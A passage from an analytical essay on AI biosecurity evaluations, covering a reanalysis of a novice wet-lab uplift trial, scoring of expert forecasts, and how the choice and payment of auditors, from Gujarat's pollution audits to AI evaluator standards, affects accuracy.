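In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, reexamined the trial's chat transcripts and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026). They looked at the DNA task, where participants first had to choose the right materials and method. A good model should be able to do this on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the correct materials, but many of them had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 made a final attempt that could have worked, and 12 succeeded.

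Of the 56 people, 12 (about 21%) got through the hands-on stage, but the rate was 41% among the 29 who had the right materials. Poor manual skill therefore explains less of the failure than it seemed to, and bad advice explains more. Nobody can know how the other 27 would have done with the right materials, and the figures come from the AI group alone, so they don't measure uplift. Rodriguez and colleagues also chose this analysis after they knew the result, so it is post hoc, like the combined estimate of 1.4.

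The reanalysis matters because models can stop giving bad advice much faster than people can gain experience at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and that they respond better to badly written prompts. The researchers expect that new trials could find more uplift. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published the same day, introduces 100 tasks in which models interpret raw data from routine experiments, and reports progress between its GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra models. Both findings concern the quality of what models write. Another laboratory trial would be needed to test whether a novice with a 2026 model would produce a better sample, and Active Site says it is committed to repeating its trial.

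### How companies have used such results

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in May 2025, a month before the Active Site trial began and nine months before its results came out. According to Zhang and colleagues, novices in Anthropic's own tests made notably better plans for acquiring biological weapons with Claude's help, and this finding contributed to the decision. Zhang and colleagues complain that earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants. Even if Anthropic's evidence was thin, the company acted cautiously, against its interest in an unrestricted product.

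Luca Righetti, a senior author on the laboratory trial who works at METR, argues that companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows they are urgently needed. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running, so a company can't run one before each release. Righetti proposes running them about twice a year to check whether the quicker benchmark tests can be trusted. A company could then tighten the safeguards on a model it had already released. That wouldn't work for an open-weight model, because the developer can't withdraw it after release.

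Righetti reports that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat. That seems fair, but removing safeguards because of the result would be much harder to defend. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and more skilled users or better tools might get more from the same models.

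Zhang and colleagues write in their summary that 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. In their results section, they make the weaker claim that these participants gave no indication of difficulty. Participants who didn't mention a problem may not have had one, or may not have thought it worth writing down.

### What a preregistered capability test would state

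A developer could register a test of its next model in a page or two. The entries below use invented figures.

| Item | What the developer would register |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, with filters off, and what happens if a newer one appears during the test |
| Effort | Ten hours of training for each participant, all the tools a customer can use, no limit on tokens |
| Task and comparison | One main outcome, judged blind, for people with the model and people with only the internet |
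| Size and stopping point | 300 people per group for eight weeks, with no analysis by group before the end |
| Threshold | Stronger safeguards if the model may double the success rate |
| Pass | The whole 95% interval for uplift is below 2 |
| Any other result | Stronger safeguards stay on until a further test gives a pass |

In the Active Site trial, participants gained access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended, so the result can't be attributed to any single model. Zhang and colleagues also added a model halfway through their study.

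The rule for a pass matters most. If "no significant difference" counts as a pass, a developer can pass almost any model by running a small trial on a very hard task. A small trial works against the developer if the whole interval must lie below 2, because small trials give wide intervals. Under that rule, the mid-2025 models would not have passed, because Active Site's interval runs up to 2.62, even though the trial found no significant benefit.

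Such a rule requires a large trial when few people succeed without AI. If 6.6% succeed unaided and the model gives no help at all, the developer would need roughly 460 people in each group for an 80% chance of passing. If 30% of novices could complete the task unaided, about 76 per group would be enough, which is almost exactly the number Active Site had. A developer would therefore have good reason to choose an easier task, so someone independent would have to check before the trial began that success at the task was still relevant to the harm.

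## Expert forecasts of the biology trial, scored against its result

Seventy-seven people forecast the results of Active Site's biology trial before Active Site published them. None could revise a forecast after seeing the results, so the trial allows retrospective scoring, which means grading past findings and forecasts against what happened later. The same method works on an evaluator's capability findings if the evaluator stated them precisely enough that they could turn out wrong.

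### Measuring accuracy and bias

The usual measure of accuracy for probabilities is the Brier score. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. If you believe an event has a 70% chance, you can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by saying it is certain.

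MacKay (2025) points out in *Who has the best probabilities?* that this incentive weakens when only the winner gets a prize. While leading a football prediction tournament with a few games to go, MacKay switched to more cautious probabilities than the calculated ones to protect the lead. Evaluators might do the same when competing for a contract that goes to whoever scores best.

Squaring the errors removes their direction, so the Brier score can't show bias. Suppose three evaluators estimate the chance that each of four models has some ability, and later tests show which models have it (the numbers are invented).

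| | Has the ability? | Evaluator A | Evaluator B | Evaluator C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Yes | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Model 2 | Yes | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Model 3 | No | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Model 4 | No | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Brier score | | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Average signed error | | +20 points | −20 points | 0 |

The average signed error is the same calculation without the squaring. It shows that A leans towards alarm and B towards leniency, while C's errors cancel out.

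When forecasters give ranges, a second check is whether about 80% of results fall inside their 80% intervals. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) applied this check to six AI models that predicted the results of economics experiments. Five models' intervals contained between 75% and 83% of the results, which is consistent with good calibration, but GPT-5.1's contained only 65%.

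Intervals that are too narrow show overconfidence, but not necessarily bias in one direction. The Irish Times (2024) reports on a study of 16,559 economic forecasts, in which professional forecasters were 53% confident on average but right only 23% of the time. Yet the study found little optimistic bias, according to *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024). Comparing how many results fall above and below the intervals can reveal bias. If 20 of 100 results fall outside an evaluator's intervals, we would expect 10 on each side if the evaluator is unbiased, but 18 above and 2 below would suggest that it understates what models can do.

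### What forecasters expected of the trial

In August 2025, Active Site contacted the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes the survey that followed. The institute questioned 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The main question was what share of novices would complete all three core laboratory tasks. In the trial, 6.6% of the internet group and 5.2% of the AI group did.

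| Forecasters | Median for internet group | Error | Median for AI group | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | +2 points | 16% | +11 points |
| Virologists | 30% | +23 points | 40% | +35 points |
| All 77 | 12% | +5 points | 27% | +22 points |

The median biosecurity expert was between the other two groups.

Some of these apparent forecasting errors may reflect chance variation in a small trial. In the internet group, 5 of 76 people succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 3% to 14%, so the overall forecast of 12% could have been right. In the AI group, 4 of 77 succeeded, which is compatible with a rate of about 2% to 13%. The forecast of 27% for that group was almost certainly too high, and the superforecasters' 16% probably was too.

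The virologists' largest mistake was expecting 30% of novices to succeed with the internet alone, perhaps because they underestimated how hard their own routine work is for a beginner. The ratio of each group's median forecasts with and without AI is a rough measure of how much they expected AI to help. The virologists expected AI to raise the success rate by about a third, and the superforecasters expected AI to double it. The virologists were closer on this measure, since the trial's later combined estimate was that AI multiplied the success rate by about 1.4.

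The virologists overestimated more than the biosecurity experts, who have some reason to want evidence of danger. The virologists have less obvious reason to want it, so the difference between the groups isn't evidence that this motive inflated the forecasts. Active Site's own team had overestimated in much the same way when it planned the size of the trial.

The superforecasters' lead over the experts is also uncertain, because the differences between groups were not statistically significant. When the institute repeatedly resampled its respondents, the three groups kept the same order in just over 75% of the samples. Parry and colleagues call this robust, but it leaves a fair chance that other members of the same professions would have finished in a different order.

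### How the result changed views of the risk

The institute also asked how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, now knowing the trial's result and one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2% and the estimates moved closer together. They may have converged because of the trial's result or because the respondents had seen one another's forecasts, and agreement doesn't show that the estimates are right.

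The institute scored everyone's forecasts on 12 questions about the trial. The 15 most accurate forecasters were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.18% before the result and 0.10% afterwards, somewhat lower than the full group's. But their individual views still differed widely, so accuracy about the trial wasn't associated with any one view of the danger.

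The forecasters then predicted the result of repeating the trial with 2026 models. Their median forecast for the AI group was a 7% success rate, and half of them gave answers between 6% and 7.5%. Even if each novice has exactly a 7% chance of success, a trial of the same size has only about an 18% chance of a result in that range, because with 77 people only five successes would fall within it. The forecasters may also have relied too heavily on a trial of old models. The researchers who later reread its transcripts expect more uplift from new models.

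### An earlier underestimate

An earlier survey by the institute erred in the opposite direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports the views of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3% in 2028. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in virology experiments. Several other AI abilities raised the estimate by a similar amount.

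The median respondent expected AI to match the top team only after 2030, according to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the full paper. The institute and SecureBio then compared models with five teams of virologists and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the best team by April 2025, months after the survey. The median forecast was therefore more than five years too late. AI had probably also gained a second ability covered by the survey, answering long questions about biological threats well.

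Strong scores of this kind are now common. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores of 48% to 61% for several models on a related test about human pathogens, where 31% is enough to beat the median expert answering questions in their own field.

The survey covered 13 possible abilities, and only those that arrived early can be scored so far, so any errors found must be forecasts that were too late. If some of the other abilities take until 2045, the experts' forecasts for those will have been too early, but these errors can't be counted yet. A fairer test uses questions with fixed closing dates. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters, and 38 of its 172 questions had closed by the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. On four questions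 about AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. Both groups therefore underestimated AI progress on those questions, the superforecasters more than the experts. The order was reversed for the biology trial.

Forecasters underestimated how well models would answer questions and overestimated how well novices would do in the lab with those answers. These errors are compatible, but averaging them might give a result near zero and make a group look unbiased, so a scorer should calculate the signed error separately for each kind of question.

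The two surveys' estimates of risk are harder to reconcile. The first panel estimated that the annual risk would rise to 1.5% once models matched the top virologists. Models had done that by April 2025, yet the second panel, surveyed later, gave a median of 0.3% for 2028, even though its definition of the disaster was slightly broader. The panels were different, and the second may have doubted that the test mattered or not known that models had passed it. People may also give a higher number when a question describes a specific danger and asks them to reconsider. A company that quotes only one of these figures is choosing between two medians from the same institute.

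### How many resolved forecasts it takes

A single trial can show that a forecast was wrong, but not that the forecaster is badly calibrated, because someone who gives 10% to an event that then happens may have been unlucky. The institute's 12 questions help less than 12 separate trials would, because they all depended on the same novices in the same laboratory. If the work proves harder than expected, most of the forecasts will be wrong in the same direction.

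MacKay calculates how many questions it takes to distinguish skill from luck. Over 100 questions with true chances near 50%, a forecaster who is wrong by 10 percentage points on every question still has a 16% chance of beating someone who knows the true probabilities. Over 400 questions, the chance falls to about 2%. Checking intervals can take fewer questions. About 30 independent results are enough to distinguish, with reasonable confidence, a forecaster whose 80% intervals contain 65% of results from one whose intervals contain 80%.

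In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate overall, so even 38 resolved questions were not enough to distinguish the groups. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule of predicting no change. In the biology trial, following that rule would have meant predicting no benefit from AI, which would have been more accurate than the median forecast. The Belfer Center counted 1,120 evaluation findings, which would be enough to score the field as a whole if the evaluators had attached probabilities to them.

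### Warnings that people act on

Suppose an evaluator warns that a model could help attackers, the developer adds filters, and no attack follows. The warning may have prevented an attack, or there may have been none to prevent. An evaluator that benefits from alarm can credit its warning for every year without an attack, while a company that resents the cost of the filters can cite the same years as proof of a false alarm.

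Stating the forecast with and without safeguards is a partial remedy. In its earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to assume that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. Their median estimate of the annual epidemic risk was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% when they also assumed that AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required synthetic DNA companies to screen customers and orders. If those safeguards are adopted and no epidemic follows, that alone doesn't show that an expert who gave both estimates raised a false alarm.

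But only one of the two situations will ever occur, so nobody can score the predicted difference between them, which is the effect the safeguards are supposed to have. The harm is also too rare to test the estimates against. A year without an epidemic has a probability of 98.75% under the first estimate and 99.6% under the second, so it hardly favours either. It would take about 200 years without an epidemic to reject an annual risk of 1.5% at the usual 5% level. MacKay describes a scoring rule for rare disasters such as earthquakes, which penalises forecasters slightly for each needless alarm and heavily for a missed disaster. It gives forecasters a better reason to be honest, but there would still be almost no disasters to score.

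A warning usually rests on several earlier claims, though, and those can be tested without waiting for the harm. The forecasts below are invented.

| Step in the warning | A forecast that can be scored | Would new safeguards spoil the test? |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the knowledge | 80% chance that it beats the median virologist on a named test by June | No, if testers switch the filters off |
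| The knowledge helps novices | 40% chance that novices with the model succeed at least twice as often in a laboratory trial | No, if testers switch the filters off |
| Attackers can get past the filters | 30% chance that a hired team does so within 40 hours | No, but the forecast has to name the version of the filters |
| Others will soon have the ability | 60% chance that an open-weight model gets the same score within a year | Hardly, unless developers hold back open models |

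An evaluator that repeatedly gets the first two steps right deserves more trust about what models can do, but not automatically about its estimate of the final harm. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between people's accuracy on short-run questions and their views of long-run risks were all close to zero.

### Why "cannot rule out" escapes scoring

When an evaluator writes that it "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability, no later result can contradict it, because it hasn't said whether the model has the ability. As Barnett and Thiergart argue, tests establish only what a model can do at a minimum, so the phrase is true of nearly every model. An evaluator could use it whether it thinks the chance that the model has the ability is 1% or 90%.

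The phrase isn't a forecast, but it can still be a sensible reason for precautions when the harm would be severe and the safeguards impose little burden. Suppose an evaluator uses it for 20 models, and one proves to have the ability. If readers take the phrase to mean 50%, the evaluator's Brier score is 0.25. Someone who said 5% each time would have a better score, about 0.05. An evaluator who prefers a reassuring result can say "We found no evidence that the model can do this", which is just as hard to prove wrong. Adding a probability, a test and a date would make either claim possible to check.

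### The missing record

No evaluator or AI company appears to have published a scored record of its own past dangerous-capability findings. Epoch AI did a similar check on GPQA, a general science test, by comparing the scores developers reported for models released between 2023 and 2025 with its own runs. Most matched closely. This suggests that companies calculate their scores correctly, but the comparison didn't cover any test that triggers safeguards, where a company may prefer a low score.

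Other people have forecast companies' findings. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* describes a survey in which forecasters predicted whether OpenAI's own risk ratings would rise during 2025 in four categories, including hacking and the combined category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cotra registered answers in December 2024 and later scored them on the blog Planned Obsolescence. A similar question on the forecasting site Metaculus had a 10% forecast that OpenAI would report a rating of High or above in the weapons category by the end of the year. All of these questions are settled by what OpenAI reports, even if it wrongly rates its model as safe, so they test the forecasters and not the accuracy of the ratings.

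Such forecasts also depend on what people believe about the company's motives. The median forecast in the 2025 survey was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Epoch AI read a few dozen of the forecasters' explanations and found that many had expected companies to be more reluctant than they were to report high scores that would bring scrutiny.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, keeps a simple public record of its predictions, so readers can see which ones were wrong. Since 2018 it has graded 69 of them, 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. The publisher does the grading itself, and the tally can't show calibration without stated probabilities.

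A record for evaluators would need an entry for every finding, including those that never reached a press release. Each entry would give the model version, the test set-up, the probability, the date for checking it and the evidence that would prove it wrong. It would also state which answer would benefit the evaluator, because without that nobody can tell whether the errors tend to favour the evaluator. Few of the findings described here could be entered as they stand. Anthropic's severity ratings for software flaws could be, because outside reviewers checked many of them, but someone would first have to settle how to measure the lag in CAISI's estimate that a Chinese model was eight months behind.

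Suppose a developer reports 40 times, with 90% confidence each time, that a model lacks some ability, and later tests show that it was right 30 times. If its confidence had been justified and the findings were independent, the chance of 30 or fewer correct findings would be only about 1 in 200. But forty findings about one model could all be wrong because the testers gave it too small a budget, so the record should cover many models and more than one team. Someone other than the developer should also decide which later tests count, because the developer could dismiss unwelcome tests as unfair.

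## Who chooses and pays the auditor, from Gujarat's factories to AI companies

In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists checked pollution auditors' work by sending a second team to repeat some of their measurements. They also changed who chose and paid the auditors at about half of the factories, and the auditors' reports from those factories became much more accurate. AI companies still choose most of the outsiders who test their unreleased models, and the new rules for outside evaluators mostly leave that choice to the companies.

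### Factories that hired their own auditors

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and send a report to the factory and the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a market in which each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

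As safeguards, the system required audit teams to have scientific qualifications and renew their certification every two years, and no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row. The regulator could also strike off an auditor for an inaccurate report. But it thought the reports too unreliable to use and gave them little more than a formal review.

Factories that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At such low prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

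### What the economists changed

The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. For 240 of them, the old system continued. The other 233 got a package of four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central pool of money paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
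- Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a repeat but got no warning of the visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

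Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the factories under the old system, which let the researchers compare the auditors' accuracy in the two groups.

### False reports and real pollution

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust). In 73% of cases, the reported figure was between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass but not low enough to look suspicious. When the colleges repeated the measurements, 59% of readings were over the limit and only 19% fell in that range.

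Across all pollutants, about 56% of the repeat readings met the limit. The auditors' readings met it 29 percentage points more often, and Duflo and colleagues count that gap as false reports of compliance. The four changes cut these false reports by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting remained, since 39% of the reformed group's particulate readings were still in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeats.

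Some auditing firms worked in both groups at once (15 of the 34 firms in the second year). These firms reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at factories where the researchers had assigned and paid them. The terms of the job therefore mattered a great deal, and the improvement didn't depend on recruiting more honest firms. Much of the debate about METR, however, concerns its staff's friends and former employers.

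The factories also responded to the reform. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. A few extremely dirty factories in the other group account for part of this difference. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, although the researchers had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

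The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The dirtiest factories made nearly all of the pollution cuts, and they were also the most likely to be punished. The regulator threatened closure or disconnected the power in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Accurate reports changed behaviour where somebody was likely to act on them. The Belfer Center's count of company responses suggests that such action is often doubtful in AI.

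### Why nobody knows which change worked

Every factory in the reformed group got random assignment of auditors, central payment and repeat measurements together, so the experiment can't show what any one of these changes would have achieved alone. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each change separately.

When the accuracy bonus began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported in the reformed group rose by about 0.26 standard deviations. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't assign it at random, so another change at the same time could explain the rise. Auditors whose readings had recently been repeated also became more accurate at factories under the old system, presumably because they realised that someone might check there too.

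Higher pay probably did little by itself. Auditors in the reformed group earned about 21,000 rupees more per audit, but doing the measurements properly cost about 26,000 rupees more than skipping them, so an auditor who cared only about that year's profit would still have invented the readings.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the four changes reinforce each other. If factories can still choose their auditors, paying auditors from a central pool doesn't stop factories from shopping for a lenient one. Repeat measurements alone have the same weakness, because a reputation for leniency still brings in business. This is economic reasoning, not an experimental result, but it gives reason to doubt that the easiest of the four changes would produce an 80% improvement by itself.

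### How far the comparison with AI holds

The engineering colleges could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same technology. AI evaluators can also repeat a test, and this is easier in one respect, because a developer can store the exact version of a model while a factory's emissions vary from day to day. But a model's score depends on elicitation. Two teams that stop at the same low token limit will agree on a score that is far too low. If the second team instead uses a larger budget and gets a higher score, the first team may have been honest but short of money.

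A bonus for matching the repeat test could therefore encourage evaluators to copy one another's set-up. The bonus would work better if the checkers had more time, computing power and access than the original evaluator, and if it depended on how much of the model's ability the evaluator had found compared with the checkers.

AI evaluators also produce far fewer results. The Gujarat audit reports contained more than 13,000 readings over the two years. If an auditor files ten false readings and checkers repeat a random 20% of all readings, the chance that they repeat at least one of the false ones is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. For an AI evaluator that publishes two misleading findings a year, the chance would be only 36%. To raise it to 89%, the checkers would have to repeat about two thirds of all findings. That might be affordable for a hacking benchmark, but hardly for a laboratory trial as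 long and costly as Active Site's.

Random assignment needs many auditors. In Gujarat, 42 firms worked in the first year, and more of them wanted to join the reformed system than it could use. Only a handful of organisations can test a leading AI model for biological or hacking abilities, and many of them share funders and former colleagues. If only two are qualified for a job, the company has a good idea of which one it will get. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs, as METR's staff do at Anthropic. A fixed term of several years would stop a company from dropping a critical evaluator, but it would also give the two sides more time to become friends.

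Someone also has to make the company accept the auditor it is assigned. Gujarat's regulator could order a factory to do so, but if a private body in the United States assigned METR to a company that didn't want it, the company could refuse.

Auditors in Gujarat were under pressure almost entirely to report low readings, but AI evaluators may also gain from reporting high ones. The Gujarat bonus formula would handle this badly because it averaged an auditor's errors across pollutants before scoring accuracy, so a reading that was too high could cancel one that was too low. An AI version would have to penalise each error separately. Who funded the central pool would also matter. Donors worried about AI might favour evaluators who reported alarming results when they renewed their grants, while a compulsory fee set in advance would give companies and donors less bargaining power.

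In Gujarat, a cluster of readings just below the limit was a sign of false reporting. Without any new institution, a researcher could look for the same pattern in AI companies' results near their own thresholds. Anthropic's private estimate that its research speed-up was just below 2 would be one data point. The researcher would need many more, from companies that state their thresholds as numbers, and would also need repeat tests to rule out innocent explanations, as Duflo and colleagues did.

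### Credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Another study they cite found that, within a single agency, the surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team closer to the business side. The size of the difference between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

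An AI evaluator that hopes for more work from the same company is in a similar position. But a rating can eventually be checked against whether the borrower pays, whereas most warnings about AI never get such a clear test. Letting investors pay the evaluator wouldn't remove the bias in AI either. An investor deciding whether to buy shares in a developer wants an accurate report, but one who already owns shares may prefer a reassuring report.

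In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the rating agencies that required them to be paid upfront. An agency that has already been paid can't lose that fee by giving a poor rating, but it can still lose the next job.

### Four sets of rules for AI evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that includes METR, has written a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, has published an account of how it applies AEF-1 to its own tests.

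On 18 September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter about embedded evaluators, signed by more than 100 people, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions: independence, a range of viewpoints, openness, protection from retaliation, and access like that of a company's senior risk staff.

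Developers of general-purpose AI models can voluntarily follow the European Union's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that the code specifies when a developer needs an independent assessment.

The White House Accord is also voluntary. Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026.

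| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who may publish | Who rechecks the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory | The auditor reports to the factory and regulator | Almost nobody |
| Gujarat, reformed system | The researchers, at random | A central pool | The auditor reports to the factory and regulator | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings |
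| AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it | The company and evaluator, by agreement | The company may cover costs, whatever the result | The evaluator, after removing confidential material | No outside body |
| Open letter | The company | Left open, but pay can't depend on findings | The evaluator, after limited redactions | Other embedded evaluators may disagree openly |
| EU Code of Practice | The company | Left open | The company passes available reports to the EU's AI Office | The European Commission can test the model itself |
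| White House Accord | The company | Presumably the company | The dated commitments don't cover this | A committee of the company's own board reviews compliance |

All four leave the choice of evaluator to the company. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, takes an even looser position, writing that developers "may engage" outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. It also describes "confirmatory" assessments, in which an outsider examines how the developer ran its tests and whether the evidence supports the conclusions. These come close to a recheck, but the outsider reviews the developer's approach rather than applying an independent method.

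AEF-1 and the letter are strongest on publication. SecureBio writes its own reports and shows them to developers before publication so that developers can flag confidential business information. Developers can't use this review to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding, and SecureBio states whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. It also keeps some test tasks entirely private and compares scores on them with scores on its other tasks, which can reveal whether a test has leaked.

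The letter allows only a "time-limited redaction process" to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. This might mean that companies must finish redacting by a deadline or that the redactions expire. The exception for intellectual property could cover much of what Anthropic removed from METR's study of the company's research speed. The letter also says that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they evaluate, which would seem to rule out Anthropic's current arrangement with Accenture.

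Under the EU Code, a developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it has searched and found no qualified evaluator. Because so few evaluators are available, the second exception could apply often.

European law allows something like Gujarat's repeat measurements. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. By April 2026, it had drafted detailed rules for these evaluations. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) is a response to that draft from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks. Because the Commission can choose whether to use this power, evaluators and developers have a much less definite reason to be careful than Gujarat's auditors, who knew that one reading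 in five would be repeated.

Under the White House timetable, auditors could start work a month before there are agreed standards to audit against. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety" by the end of December, but their minimum standards for internal controls don't have to be in place until 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date is set for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor of its choice. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the Accord binding, which would make it harder to leave but wouldn't by itself change who picks the auditor.

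### Bak-Coleman's case against AEF-1

People involved in the AI Evaluator Forum responded to Bak-Coleman's first essay on the Forum's ties to the industry by pointing to the AEF-1 standard. Bak-Coleman (2026) replied on 3 December in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard is full of loopholes.

The clearest gap in AEF-1's checklist concerns jobs. The question is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors", which leaves out someone who left the company last month or has an offer to join it. During METR's study of Anthropic's research speed, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR could still correctly answer "No". A contributor to METR's risk report on four companies had recently left one of them, OpenAI, and the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't show this. Scientific journals usually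 ask about past ties as well. PNAS, for example, counts interests from the previous 48 months.

AEF-1 bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but doesn't expressly bar a rival from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A rival's stake would also create a different bias from the one critics usually worry about, because Anthropic might benefit from a harsh finding about OpenAI.

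Bak-Coleman also objects that the standard is too relaxed about family, friends and colleagues, and lets evaluators' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The most fundamental complaint is that AEF-1 can't deal with future access, because no checklist of current jobs and shareholdings will show whether an evaluator hopes to be invited back.

In partial defence of the standard, it also has a general rule that evaluators must clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, and a job offer from the company under test would seem to qualify. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for the job talks, so readers could learn about them despite the narrow question. But a general rule relies on evaluators to recognise their own conflicts, and a specific question about offers and recent employment would be easy to add. In its letter, published before this criticism, the Forum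 called AEF-1 one example of suitable terms and said that "far more work will be necessary".

Even with better disclosure, evaluators would depend on the company for future access. Changing that would require a rule that stops the company from deciding which evaluators return, such as a fixed term or assignment by someone else.

### Other ways to pay, and an auditor of auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) goes further than AEF-1 on several of these points. It recommends that auditors disclose all financial relationships and that standard contract terms prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. It also proposes cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction. Depending on its length, such a period could cover both the recent employee and the evaluator with a job offer.

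They are more tentative about payment. They say that people should "urgently" explore models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, which is more a call for research and trials than a finished plan. That caution seems right, because the best evidence that changing the payment can help is the Gujarat experiment, which tested payment only together with three other changes. It also took place in an industry where auditors had instruments that could measure actual pollution levels.

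Brundage and colleagues also define four levels of assurance that an audit can provide. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. The best current practice reaches the lowest level, and the top two are not yet feasible, so even a well-paid and independent auditor would have to take a good deal on trust. They want audit findings to expire when the assumptions behind them stop being true, because a change to a model can make a report misleading within days.

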